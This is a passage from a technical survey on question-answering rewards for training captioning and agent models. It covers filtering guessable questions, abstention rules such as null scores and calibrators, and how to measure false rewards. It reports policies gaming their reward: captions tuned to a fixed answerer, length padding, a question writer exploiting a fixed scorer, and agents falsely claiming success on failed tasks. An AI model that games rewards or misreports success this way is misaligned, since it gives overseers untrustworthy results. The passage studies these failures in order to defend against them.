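On a wider set of eleven benchmarks, again with a language model answering from captions alone, training raised the average score from 39.9 to 48.3, matching Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model more than twenty times larger. When Xing and colleagues replaced the questions with a vision-language model that graded captions directly, the average reached only 42.5. But the benchmark test closely resembles the training reward, and its answering model is a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. A policy that had only learned to write captions suited to that model would also score well.

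A second experiment avoids this problem. Xing and colleagues used the trained policy to caption large image collections, trained new vision-language models on the captions, and tested them on twelve benchmarks with the images in view. Models trained on the new captions for images from DenseFusion-1M, an existing dataset, averaged 59.9, compared with 57.1 for models trained on the original captions. The new models were trained and tested without CapRL's answerer, so its lucky guesses can't explain their scores.

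Xing and colleagues also tested the filter by training one policy on 20,000 examples that passed it and another on 20,000 that failed because the questions leaked their answers. The second policy scored 1.1 points lower on average. They explain that the answerer can do well on leaky questions even when a caption has little to do with the image, so better captions don't reliably raise the reward. They add that the filter is strict and that some rejected questions leak little or not at all.

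The published scores for the filtered questions match those of the two-question run above, which averaged 48.5. If the two runs are the same, training on the leaky questions still produced about 6.8 of the 7.9 points gained over the untrained policy, and filtering added only about 1.1.

A simple model shows why forced guessing does so little harm here. Suppose a caption supplies a share *s* of the facts that the questions ask for, and the answerer guesses among four options for the rest. The expected reward is then

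*s* + (1 − *s*)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75*s*

Even with guessing, a more informative caption scores higher on average, and the 0.25 that all captions share cancels when training compares captions of the same image. But guessing makes real differences between captions harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose one caption covers half the facts, another covers three quarters, and each is tested with four independent questions. If the answerer abstained whenever it lacked the fact, and abstaining scored zero, the expected gap between the captions would widen from 0.19 to 0.25 with only a little more random variation. That would separate them about as well as asking six questions instead of four.

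In CapRL, going from four questions to eight made no difference, so abstention would probably have added little. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that some question-answering rewards don't need a threshold. Xing and colleagues didn't try an answerer that could abstain, and guessing does less harm in their setting because the questions had already passed a blind test and each caption got a fixed number of tries. In EAGER, by contrast, a question stays open until the answerer gets it right, so one lucky guess uses up the whole bonus.

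### One blind trial or ten

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, go further in filtering. Their benchmark is for rating captions, not for training models. It has 33,027 questions about 657 images, including photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. To find guessable questions, they had the language model Qwen2.5-72B answer each one ten times without the image, with the options reshuffled. They told the model that it couldn't see the image and had to choose an option anyway. They discarded any question on which its accuracy exceeded a cut-off slightly above chance.

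A single trial is a poor test because a model won't answer a guessable question correctly every time. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time without the image, the question has a 0.40 chance of surviving one trial. If we run ten trials and discard any question with five or more correct answers, that chance falls to about 0.17. The table compares this illustrative rule with some others. In the table, a sound question has four options, and the model gets it right 25% of the time without the image.

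| Blind trials | Correct answers needed to discard | Chance that the guessable question survives | Chance of losing a sound question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 or more | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5 or more | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 4 or more | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Four trials catch most guessable questions, but at this cut-off they also remove a quarter of the sound ones. Ten trials make it possible either to keep more sound questions or to remove more guessable ones. For a training reward, removing more guessable questions is usually better, because a lost sound question can be replaced by writing another, while a guessable one that remains can reward guessing throughout training.

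These figures assume that the trials are independent. If a hint always leads the model to the same option, the model is right every time or never, and repeating the trial adds nothing. A question that always misleads the model, such as one about a blue frisbee that the model expects to be red, is kept however many trials are run. It does no harm, because an empty caption scores less than a quarter on it.

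The choice of model for the blind test also matters. CaptionQA uses Qwen2.5-72B both to filter the questions and to answer them, so the test measures the guesses that would affect the score. CapRL filters with a vision-language model but answers with a separate text model, which may guess correctly using knowledge that the filter lacks.

Testing questions one by one can also reveal leaks that an overall average hides. *SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,071 questions about videos from smart glasses. GPT-5.2 answered 31.34% correctly without any video, not far above the 27.49% expected by chance. But it got 36.63% on questions about the shape of the wearer's route, where chance was 21.43%, and scored slightly below chance on relative direction. Giving GPT-5.2 a caption of each video left its overall score at 31.34%, which might have looked like modest evidence that captions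 helped if it had not also been tested without them.

A blind test, which withholds the caption, can't detect questions that a model can answer by elimination once it has part of the caption. Suppose a question asks what a child is holding, and the options are a bucket, a snow shovel, a briefcase and a violin. Without a caption, a model may do little better than chance. Given a caption that mentions only a sunny beach, it will probably choose the bucket. The remedy is to write wrong options that also fit the scene, such as a ball or an ice cream.

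### Paying for "cannot answer"

Even a well-filtered question leaves the answerer with a one-in-four guess. CaptionQA therefore adds the option "Cannot answer from the caption" to every question except yes/no questions. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong choice scores 0, and the added option scores

1/*K* + 0.05

where *K* is the number of ordinary options. With four of them, abstention scores 0.30, while a blind guess averages 0.25. With three, the figures are 0.38 and 0.33.

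The bonus is useful only if the answerer uses the option to abstain. Without a caption, Qwen2.5-72B abstained on 92.61% of questions. GPT-5 did slightly better, but Yang, Liu and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-72B because it was roughly a hundred times faster. If a quarter of Qwen's remaining answers were right by luck, it would answer about 1.8% of all questions correctly without a caption, compared with 25% if it had to answer every question.

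The answerer often abstained when captions were short, as well as when they were empty, which is the easiest case to recognise. With captions averaging about 22 words, it abstained on 74.2% of questions about spatial relations in photographs. Long captions reduced abstention on these questions by 43.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by 35.3 points. If the other answers stayed much the same, roughly four in five of the newly attempted answers were right.

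Yes/no questions have no such option, and a blind guess on them succeeds half the time. This may explain an odd result for questions about whether an object is present, many of which are yes/no. Longer captions raised accuracy on these object-presence questions by 26.7 points but reduced abstention by only 5.3 points. Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the longer captions corrected errors. Some of those errors could have been forced guesses.

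They are also willing to count lucky guesses, arguing that users care whether a caption and its reader succeed as one system. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but in training, those guesses would determine which captions the policy learns to imitate.

Suppose a designer used CaptionQA's scoring rule as a training reward. On a four-option question, an empty caption would receive 0.30 whenever the answerer abstained. If the policy adds a statement that makes the answerer choose an option, the expected reward becomes *p*, the probability that the choice is correct, so adding the statement increases the expected reward only if *p* is above 0.30.

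Under CapRL's forced choice, the corresponding threshold is 0.25, so the option to abstain makes little difference to a policy that guesses. A policy that has narrowed the frisbee's colour to three equally likely possibilities still gains by naming one, since 0.33 is more than 0.30. The rule mainly helps by giving uninformative captions a constant reward of 0.30 instead of a random 0 or 1.

A designer can raise the confidence at which making a statement is worthwhile by rewarding abstention more or by penalising wrong answers. To set this threshold at 80%, the designer would have to either award 0.80 points for abstention, or award nothing for it and deduct 4 points for a wrong answer. These two schemes rank captions identically. CaptionQA's rule is likewise equivalent to a penalty of 0.43 for a wrong answer, somewhat stricter than the 1/3 that Jeong and colleagues use.

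A higher bar makes writing nothing more attractive. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *SafeCap*, when they trained vision-language models to respond safely to images. They considered subtracting a risk penalty from a usefulness rating, but negative totals can make vague captions and blanket refusals look good by comparison. They chose usefulness × γ^risk instead, with γ between 0 and 1, which never falls below zero. A competent captioner is unlikely to write nothing at a bar of 0.30, since the models in Yang, Liu and colleagues' main results scored between 47% and 61% even when asked for a very short caption. But a policy that is right less often than the bar would earn the most reward by writing nothing.

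### What later caption training changed

Later methods have mostly focused on what the policy writes rather than on the answerer's guesses. A question-answering reward checks only the facts covered by the questions, so it does not penalize false statements about anything else. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, saw the reward keep rising late in training while the captions became less accurate. They also found that CapRL's training lowered the model's score on a measure of correctness from 67.77 to 66.91. The drop is small, but it appeared on seven of the nine datasets.

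Their remedy is a second reward. A model splits the caption into separate claims and checks up to five of them against the image. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, they compared the two rewards separately and together:

| Training reward | Questions answered from the caption (%) | Correctness of the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Question answering only | 47.90 | 81.93 |
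| Correctness only | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both | 55.34 | 83.09 |

When the reward measured only correctness, the policy could score well by making a few safe claims, which would explain why its captions answered so few questions.

Tang and colleagues also changed the questions. Four different models write them, about ten per image, and the program gradually stops using those for which every caption, or no caption, leads to the correct answer. It does this for efficiency, because such questions don't distinguish between captions. But this would also remove a question whose wording gives the answer away, even if it had passed a blind test.

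Yang, Xing and colleagues extend CapRL to videos in CapRL++ and likewise use several question writers. Some of the new questions ask when an event happens, which is harder to guess from general knowledge than the colour of a familiar object. Their length reward is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072, which stops extreme padding but still allows very long captions.

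Length was already an issue with the original CapRL. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports that CapRL training raised the model's CaptionQA score from 70.0 to 82.6, so training without abstention produced captions that did well with a different answerer that could abstain. But average caption length also tripled, from 131 to 403, which probably accounts for part of the gain. On CapArena, where a model judges which of two captions is better, the score fell from −34.0 to −50.6. Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge and found a rise instead, from −6.89 to 17.56, so the loss of general quality may depend on the judge.

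Ye and colleagues dropped questions altogether. Their reward checks the caption's claims against the image, measures how much of a reference caption it covers, and grades its language. Starting from the same model as CapRL, they reached only 75.0 on CaptionQA, but their captions averaged 175 in length and had a CapArena score of −3.8. *VCap* (2026) also returns to grading captions directly, using a model that sees the image and a reference caption.

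SafeCap keeps a text-only answerer but replaces the options with free-form answers. The caption earns a reward only if a judge decides that the answerer and the policy agree about the safety of the situation. This removes the one-in-four chance of guessing the right option, but the judge's verdict is yes or no, and a yes may be easier to get by default. If most requests are harmless, an answerer that has learned nothing from the caption will usually agree with the policy that there is no risk. Ma and colleagues limit this reward by multiplying it by a score for how much the caption describes, although the judge that gives the score isn't given the image.

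## Choosing the rule by which the answerer abstains

Filtering removes questions that a model can usually guess, but the answerer still gets some questions that the evidence doesn't settle. The rule for abstaining can depend on how probable the best answer is, how far it outscores "no answer", whether a second model predicts that it is right, or how much the evidence raised its probability.

These rules can give different results for the same reply. In the earlier example, an agent must pick up a red box in a room with no other boxes. Suppose the answerer gives "red" a probability of 0.95 from the view of the room alone and 0.96 after the agent picks up the box. The program should give the reward only in the second case.

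### A cut-off on probability or margin

The simplest rule accepts the most probable answer only if its probability reaches a cut-off γ:

answer if max_*y* *p*(*y* | question, evidence) ≥ γ

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, call this method MaxProb. It requires almost no extra computation, because the answerer computes these probabilities anyway.

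A margin rule looks at the gap between the best answer and the runner-up:

answer if *p*₁ − *p*₂ ≥ *m*

A minimum probability for the best answer and a minimum margin over the runner-up have similar effects when both are set high. If the best answer has a probability of at least 0.8, the runner-up has at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.6. The margin matters more when the probability cut-off is low. With 0.50 on "blue" and 0.48 on "red", the answerer says "blue" under a cut-off of 0.5 but abstains if the required margin is 0.1.

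In the room with one red box, both rules reward the agent too early, because "red" already has a probability of 0.95 and a margin of at least 0.90 before the agent moves. A cut-off of 0.955 would separate this case from a genuine success, but only in this room. From another angle, the answerer might give "red" a probability of 0.97 before the agent moves, and in a room with six boxes it might give only 0.93 after a genuine success.

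When answers are free text instead of options from a list, the usual equivalent is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is a weaker signal. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. The comparison used three language models and three sets of factual questions, and both methods withheld the same number of answers. On average, 59% of the answers withheld by log-probability would have been wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy.

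Semantic entropy guards better against lucky guesses, but it requires generating several answers to every question and comparing their meanings. This adds a lot of computation to a training run that queries the answerer at every step. It also wouldn't help in the one-box room, where nearly every sample would be "red".

### Beating "no answer" by a margin

A *null-score* rule treats "no answer" as a competitor and accepts the best answer only if it wins by a set amount τ:

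answer if *s*(best answer) − *s*("no answer") > τ

The idea comes from reading comprehension, where a model must find the words in a passage that answer a question. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017) gave its model a trainable "no answer" score to compare with the scores of the candidate words. *BERT* (2018) used the rule in the form above. It scored a candidate answer by adding a score for its first word and a score for its last. It scored "no answer" by adding the same two kinds of score for a marker placed before the text, and it chose τ on held-out questions.

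If the scores are log-probabilities, a τ of ln 3, or about 1.1, requires the best answer to be three times as probable as "no answer". EAGER's rule of choosing the most probable reply corresponds to τ = 0. Raising τ makes the answerer more cautious without the retraining that EAGER needs.

Retuning τ can also correct for a training set with the wrong share of unanswerable questions. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) presented SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with about two answerable questions for every unanswerable one in its training set, but about equal numbers in its test set. By Elkan's rule, that difference alone requires a τ of about ln 2, or 0.69. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that a tuned threshold did slightly better than taking the most probable reply, and they suggest that the changed proportions may be why.

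In the one-box room, a null option can separate the two cases if the answerer has learned what to look for. Suppose it puts 0.90 on "no answer" before the lift and 0.05 after it, and divides the remaining probability among the colours as before:

| | P("red") | P("no answer") | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lift | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.90 | −2.25 |
| After the lift | 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912 | 0.05 | +2.90 |

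Setting τ anywhere between these differences withholds the first reward and grants the second. The colour is nearly certain in both rows, so only the probability of "no answer" separates them. The 0.90 and 0.05 are assumptions, and whether a real answerer comes close to them depends on its negative examples.

SQuAD 2.0 illustrates how to choose those examples. Paid writers produced 53,775 unanswerable questions, each of which had to be relevant to a paragraph that contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph also mentions.

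Unanswerable questions made by simpler methods were much easier to detect. The best model at the time had an F1 score of 67.6 on the human-written set, where F1 measures overlap with the correct answer and gives full marks for a correct abstention. It scored 83.0 when the unanswerable questions came from other paragraphs of the same article, and 89.6 when a program made them by swapping words. A good score on mismatched pairs may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on near misses.

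EAGER's negative examples are also mismatched pairs. Here, the equivalent of a plausible wrong answer is an object in the room that the agent didn't touch. A useful example would pair the question "pick up the [?] box" with a record of an agent picking up a key in a room with one red box. The label is "no answer" because the agent never picks up the box, even though its colour is obvious. Borrowing instructions at random produces such examples only when the named object happens to be in the room. A designer who controls the simulator can choose instructions that name untouched objects, or cut off a successful record just before the agent lifts the object.

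Examples like these also make hints less useful, because an answerer that often sees "open the green [?]" labelled "no answer" when no green door opened can't rely on the wording alone. Lucky guesses are harder to exclude completely. If the probabilities are 0.45 for "blue", 0.45 for "red" and 0.10 for "no answer", each colour is 4.5 times as likely as "no answer", but choosing between the colours is still a coin toss.

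### How well current models recognise missing evidence

Early models were poor at this task. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, the best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 66.3, compared with 48.9 for abstaining on every question and 89.5 for people. BERT reached 83.1 later the same year. Designers can now instruct a general language model to abstain, without special training, but results vary widely between models and tasks.

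*EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land changes seen from satellites, includes 12 questions for which "insufficient evidence" is the correct answer, and runs each model on them three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, but Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. With so few questions, small differences between models could be due to chance, but a gap between 30 and 5 is unlikely to be.

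Some of the strongest models instead abstained too often. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs on questions about recognising things in the images, where abstaining counted as wrong, and it usually did so without viewing an image. On the subset of these questions that required a map, it was right in 98.0% of the runs in which it answered. An answerer this cautious would produce many missed rewards if it were used in a reward. The problem may be smaller for an answerer that receives all the evidence at once, because it can't abstain before seeing the evidence.

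In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) made questions unanswerable by removing a single piece of evidence. They used 53 linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In a puzzle on Pali, the word for "is" appears in just one example, so deleting that example leaves two questions without a word they depend on. Three leading language models were told to abstain when information was insufficient, but they rarely did so and often still gave the right answer.

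A question-answering reward could wrongly credit any of those correct answers. The models may have remembered the published puzzles, known something of the language, or inferred the missing word from related ones. Related words would be legitimate support, and Majmudar and Filatova point out that their test for missing information can't rule this out because it looks for whole words.

Average scores can hide this weakness. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) told several open models to reply "No answer" when the context lacked evidence. Llama-3.1 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an accuracy of 0.832 and an F1 of 0.896. If this is the standard two-class F1, which scores detection of one class, correct decisions on that class made up about 72% of all cases and correct decisions on the other class only 11%. The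 remaining 17% were errors, which could include more than half of the smaller class. A designer should therefore measure wrongly given and wrongly withheld rewards separately.

A null score can also come from the model's internal activations instead of its reply. The abstract of *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, reprinted in the *PreScience* benchmark (2026), describes a direction in the activations that tracks whether a question is unanswerable. Projecting the activations onto this direction gives a score to threshold. In tests on two models and four datasets, this method generalized to new datasets better than prompting or a trained classifier. It requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial answerers.

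### Predicting whether the answer is right

A *calibrator* is a separate model, usually a small one, that estimates the probability that the answerer's reply is correct. The program then applies a cut-off to this estimate instead of the answerer's own probability:

answer if *c*(question, evidence, answer) ≥ γ

Kamath and colleagues developed their abstention rule because a model's probabilities are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a version of BERT on SQuAD 1.1, whose questions about Wikipedia passages all have answers, and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another source, such as news articles. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions, so no single cut-off suits both.

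The calibrator was a random forest, a collection of simple decision trees, that used only seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third source, each labeled by whether BERT had answered it correctly. The table gives the share of questions each method could answer while staying at 80% accuracy.

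| Method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Cut-off on BERT's own probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third source | 56.1% |
| Perfect choice of which questions to answer | 74.9% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from having a calibrator at all, and the rest from showing it some unfamiliar questions.

The evidence in a question-answering reward is often unfamiliar, because a beginner's output looks unlike the examples the answerer learned from. This can make the answerer either overconfident or too cautious. EAGER's answerer, which had a trained null option, abstained too often on beginners' records. In either case, the same probability corresponds to different accuracy at different stages of training, and a calibrator can adjust for that if it has examples from each stage.

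When Kamath and colleagues had examples from the test source itself, however, adding them to BERT's own training data and using a plain cut-off worked better than training a calibrator. A designer can collect the policy's actual output during training, so a labelled sample of it may be better used to improve the answerer.

The calibrator's features also need to be chosen carefully. Removing passage length reduced the share of questions answered from 56.1% to 51.7%. But in a reward, the policy controls the length of its summary or record, so a calibrator that assigns higher confidence to longer ones would encourage the policy to write more.

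Newer calibrators, called *probes*, use the answerer's internal activations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted probes to answers marked right or wrong and compared them with semantic entropy at the same rate of abstention. In one comparison, the error rates were initially 31.5% for the probe and 31.3% for semantic entropy. After the answering model was trained further for accuracy and they refitted the probe, the rates were 26.0% and 27.4%. Once someone has labelled the answers, a probe needs very little computation per question. Keeping the answerer's parameters fixed removes one reason to refit the probe, but changes in the policy's output may still require it.

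Even a perfect calibrator doesn't solve the one-box room. "Red" is the right answer both before and after the lift, so a calibrator that predicts correctness perfectly gives both replies a probability of 1.

Experiments with unanswerable questions support the same conclusion. Kamath and colleagues used their calibrator to detect unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, and 54.0% of the replies were correct. A cut-off on BERT's probability gave 53.1%, and abstaining every time gave 48.9%. Rajpurkar and colleagues' best model, which predates BERT but had trained on unanswerable questions, got 65.1% on the full set from which Kamath and colleagues drew their sample. Recognizing that one is likely to be wrong is evidently a different skill from recognizing that a text doesn't contain the answer.

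Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of the calibrator's mistakes on HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require several facts. In each case, the calibrator strongly favoured abstaining although BERT was right. In 65% of them, the correct answer was the only phrase in the passage that could plausibly fit the question, so BERT could have found it by elimination. They consider the calibrator's low confidence justified in these cases. But its training labels recorded only whether an answer was right, so more of this training would teach it to accept such guesses.

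Changing the labels from "right" to "supported" would fix this. A person or the simulator would have to record whether the agent had lifted the box by the time it answered. The calibrator would then serve the same purpose as a null option, but as a separate model, and it would need the same near misses in its training data.

### Paying for what the evidence adds

An *evidence-gain* rule compares the probability of the expected answer with and without the evidence. Jeong and colleagues' reward for summaries, described earlier, subtracts the log-probability of the answer when a placeholder replaces the summary. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, but to reward a model for writing questions rather than for producing evidence.

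In their system, one model writes questions and another learns to answer them by searching. The question writer receives a chain of linked facts with a Wikipedia passage for each, and should write a question that can't be answered without combining them. To check this, a scoring model computes the average log-probability per token of the correct answer *A* to question *q*, given a context *c*:

ℓ(*A* | *q*, *c*) = (1/|*A*|) × sum of log *p*(each token of *A* | *q*, *c*, earlier tokens)

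The gain is the value with all the passages, minus the highest value that any shortcut achieves:

*g* = ℓ(*A* | *q*, all passages) − max over shortcuts *b* of ℓ(*A* | *q*, *b*)

The shortcuts are answering with no passage, with only the starting passage, with only the result of a single search, and with each passage in the chain by itself. Negative gains count as zero, and the formula 3 × tanh(*g*/3) keeps large ones below 3.

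Using the strongest shortcut as the baseline catches leaks that a single baseline would miss. For one question, whose chain links Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence River, the gain over the other shortcuts was +1.42. Adding the starting passage alone to the comparison lowered the gain to −0.95, so the question received no reward. The starting passage alone made each token of the answer about 2.6 times as probable as the full set of passages did.

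Leaving out a baseline lowered accuracy. With all the shortcuts included as baselines, the searching model answered an average of 37.5% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks. When the gain calculation left out the starting passage, accuracy fell to 31.6%, close to the 30.6% achieved with an untrained question writer. An older reward, based on how often the searching model failed, gave 34.3%. An evidence-gain rule that omits a major shortcut can therefore do worse than a cruder reward, although the comparison covers only one small model.

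Qian and colleagues also checked directly for shortcuts in 100 questions from each system. With their evidence-gain reward, 2% to 5% of questions were open to each type of shortcut, compared with 20% to 51% under the older reward with the same chains of facts.

The method takes fairly little compute, because the scoring model reads a fixed answer instead of generating new ones. A chain of three facts takes seven readings. Fifty updates of the question writer took 0.82 hours, compared with 7.88 hours for an earlier system, *Dr. Zero*, in which the searching model attempted each question repeatedly.

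Rewarding a policy this way runs into the same problem as Jeong and colleagues' difference: a success that was predictable from the start earns almost nothing. In the one-box room, with the first view as the baseline, the gain after the lift is

ln 0.96 − ln 0.95 ≈ 0.01

If the baseline probability is 0.95, the gain would be only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, even if the answerer became certain. A gain of at least *g*\* is possible only if the baseline probability is no higher than exp(−*g*\*). A program that requires the evidence to double the answer's probability can therefore never reward the agent when the baseline is above 0.5, however well the agent does.

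This result is right for a question writer, because a question with an obvious answer is a bad question, but it leaves an agent that has carried out a sound instruction without the reward it should get.

When training compares several attempts at the same task that share a question and a baseline, subtracting the baseline shifts every reward equally, and the comparison cancels the shift. A captioning policy trained in groups would therefore learn the same thing from the gain as from the plain log-probability. The subtraction affects such training only if the program also sets negative gains to zero or requires a minimum gain.

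The gain can also come from a partial clue. In the earlier example of a child at the beach, four options might start at 0.25 each, and a caption that mentions only a sunny beach might raise "bucket" to 0.70. That is a gain of about 1.0, although the caption doesn't mention what the child is holding. The rule still rewards the answerer for using the evidence to eliminate options, even though it discounts elimination that was possible from the start.

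Finally, a policy can learn to exploit the model that computes the gain. When Qian and colleagues kept the same scoring model for a second round of training, the searching model's reward on held-out questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. When they replaced the scoring model with the latest version of the searching model, the reward barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.373. They suggest that the question writer had adapted to the fixed model and was writing questions that were too easy for it. Most question-answering rewards also use a fixed answerer, so a policy could adapt to it in the same way.

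### Combining the rules

The table shows which kinds of guess each rule excludes and what each rule does in the one-box room. "Trained cases" means the rule works only if the training examples include guesses of that kind, labelled "no answer".

| Rule | Luck | Elimination | Hints | Reward before the lift | Reward after the lift | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability or margin cut-off | Mostly excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Paid | Paid | Almost none |
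| Null score | Mostly excluded | Trained cases | Trained cases | Withheld | Paid | Near-miss examples and training |
| Calibrator for correctness | Mostly excluded, even on unfamiliar input if trained for it | Allowed | Allowed | Paid | Paid | Answers marked right or wrong |
| Evidence gain with a minimum | Mostly excluded | Excluded if possible from the baseline | Excluded if present in the baseline | Withheld | Withheld | One extra reading per baseline |

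The null-score rule is the only one that gets both cases right, so it is the natural main rule when a task involves changing something that was visible from the start. Its weakness is the coin toss between two strong answers. A second condition, on how the probability divides among the real answers, covers that:

answer if log *p*(best) − log *p*("no answer") > τ and *p*(best) / (1 − *p*("no answer")) ≥ γ

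With τ = 0 and γ = 0.8, the program withholds the reward before the lift because "no answer" is the most probable output. It gives the reward afterwards because "red" has 96% of the probability left for colours. The tie between "blue" and "red" fails the second condition because "blue" has only half. Both conditions use probabilities that the answerer has already computed, so the second doesn't require running the answerer again.

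Evidence gain is most useful before training starts, when its baseline probability can be used as a blind test to filter questions. Filtering works less well for an agent's instructions than for captions and summaries, because filtering out "red" in the one-box room may remove the only question worth asking. A null option trained on untouched objects is a better way to handle such questions.

For summaries and captions, a designer should choose baselines that suit the task. The answer's probability with no text is always worth checking, as is its probability given only the title or general topic. Dr. Free's comparison with each single passage makes sense only when a question is supposed to require several facts, since there is nothing wrong with a summary that answers a question in one clear sentence.

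A calibrator is worth adding if the same probability from the answerer corresponds to different accuracy early and late in training. It can replace *p*(best) in the second condition, while the null score still handles elimination. If the designer can label only a few hundred of the policy's attempts, labelling them for support is more useful than labelling them for correctness, because support labels can both train and test the null option.

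Each extra condition also withholds some rewards that the policy earned. If two rules each miss 10% of earned rewards, together they miss between 10% and 20%. Their combined false reward rate is harder to predict. Two rules that each let through 10% of unsupported answers would together let through 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if both failed on the same cases. A probability cut-off and a calibrator for correctness would both fail in the one-box room, so combining them would not help there.

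## Measuring guessed reward and setting the threshold

Every rule for abstaining requires the designer to choose a threshold, such as the margin τ by which an answer must beat "no answer". The answerer's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to that choice because it counts lucky guesses as successes. The designer needs test cases for which someone already knows whether the evidence supports the answer. The designer can use these to measure how often the program rewards guesses and how often it withholds rewards for supported answers, then set the threshold according to how much harm each error does.

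### Building a test set with known support

The test set needs five kinds of case. The table gives examples for an agent told to pick up a red box, with the colour masked, and for a caption that should say what a child on a beach is holding.

| Kind of case | The agent's record | The caption |
|---|---|---|
| Empty evidence | The first view of the room, with no actions | No text |
| Evidence from another task | An agent picks up a key in a different room | A caption of another picture |
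| Only one possible answer | The only box in the room is red, and the agent never touches it | The caption mentions only the beach, and a bucket is the only option that fits |
| Half-finished work | The agent walks up to the red box and stops | The caption says that the child is holding something |
| Finished work | The agent lifts the red box | The caption mentions the bucket |

Finished work gives the missed reward rate. In all the other rows, any payment is a false reward.

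The designer should report the false reward rate separately for each kind of unsupported case, because a pooled rate depends on how many cases of each kind the test contains. Suppose a designer tests 300 cases of each kind. The program rewards none of the cases with empty evidence, 3 with evidence from another task, 60 with only one possible answer and 30 with half-finished work. The pooled rate is 7.75%. But if 60% of the policy's unsupported attempts take place in scenes with one possible answer, 30% are half-finished and 10% resemble another task, the rate during training will be about 15%. Separate rates also show what to fix. Here the rate is highest, at 20%, in cases with only one possible answer, so the answerer needs more training examples in which the agent leaves the only box alone.

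The labels have to come from something other than the answerer. In a simulator, a program can check whether the agent is holding the box, while captions need a human reader. Each question also needs its own label. If the instruction is "put the red ball next to the blue box" and the agent has only lifted the ball, the record supports "red" and "ball" but not yet "blue" or "box". Before seeing the results, the designer should settle doubtful cases, such as whether picking up a green key supports "green" in "open the green door".

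Even careful labels contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, 16.4% of the answers collected as wrong turned out to be right, because the reference answers were incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form. A person should therefore reread every apparent false reward, since a test can't measure a false-reward rate of 1% if several percent of its labels are wrong.

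Tests with empty evidence should also include nearly empty text. Gupta and Joshi describe language models that judge whether a response matches a reference answer. When the response was just one symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B wrongly approved it 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. An answerer should be harder to fool this way because it has to produce the expected answer itself, but the test takes little effort. CaptionQA's answerer, which nearly always abstained when it had no caption, might abstain less often if the caption were a single colon.

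For language-model agents, half-finished work should include records in which the agent claims to have finished, because an answerer that reads these claims might treat them as evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The share of failures with such a claim was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, in which the simulated customer could check the result independently.

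Finished work should include clumsy routes as well as direct ones, because EAGER's answerer abstained too often on records of beginners' wandering attempts. It should also cover difficult tasks. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model that checked solutions without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An average over all problems would have hidden this difference.

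### How much a clean test proves

To test EAGER's answerer for guessing, Carta and colleagues examined a hundred trajectories in which it could have guessed a masked word from the instruction's wording or by elimination, as in a room whose only box is red. They found no case in which it supplied the word right at the start.

This doesn't mean that the answerer never guesses at the start. If it guesses in a share *r* of such cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no guesses in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence makes this chance 0.05:

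*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 100 clean cases, the limit is about 3%. An answerer that guessed 1% of the time would still pass this 100-case test 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean cases.

When the test does find errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives the corresponding limit. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use it to set abstention thresholds for language models that judge other models' answers. At 95% confidence, it gives these figures:

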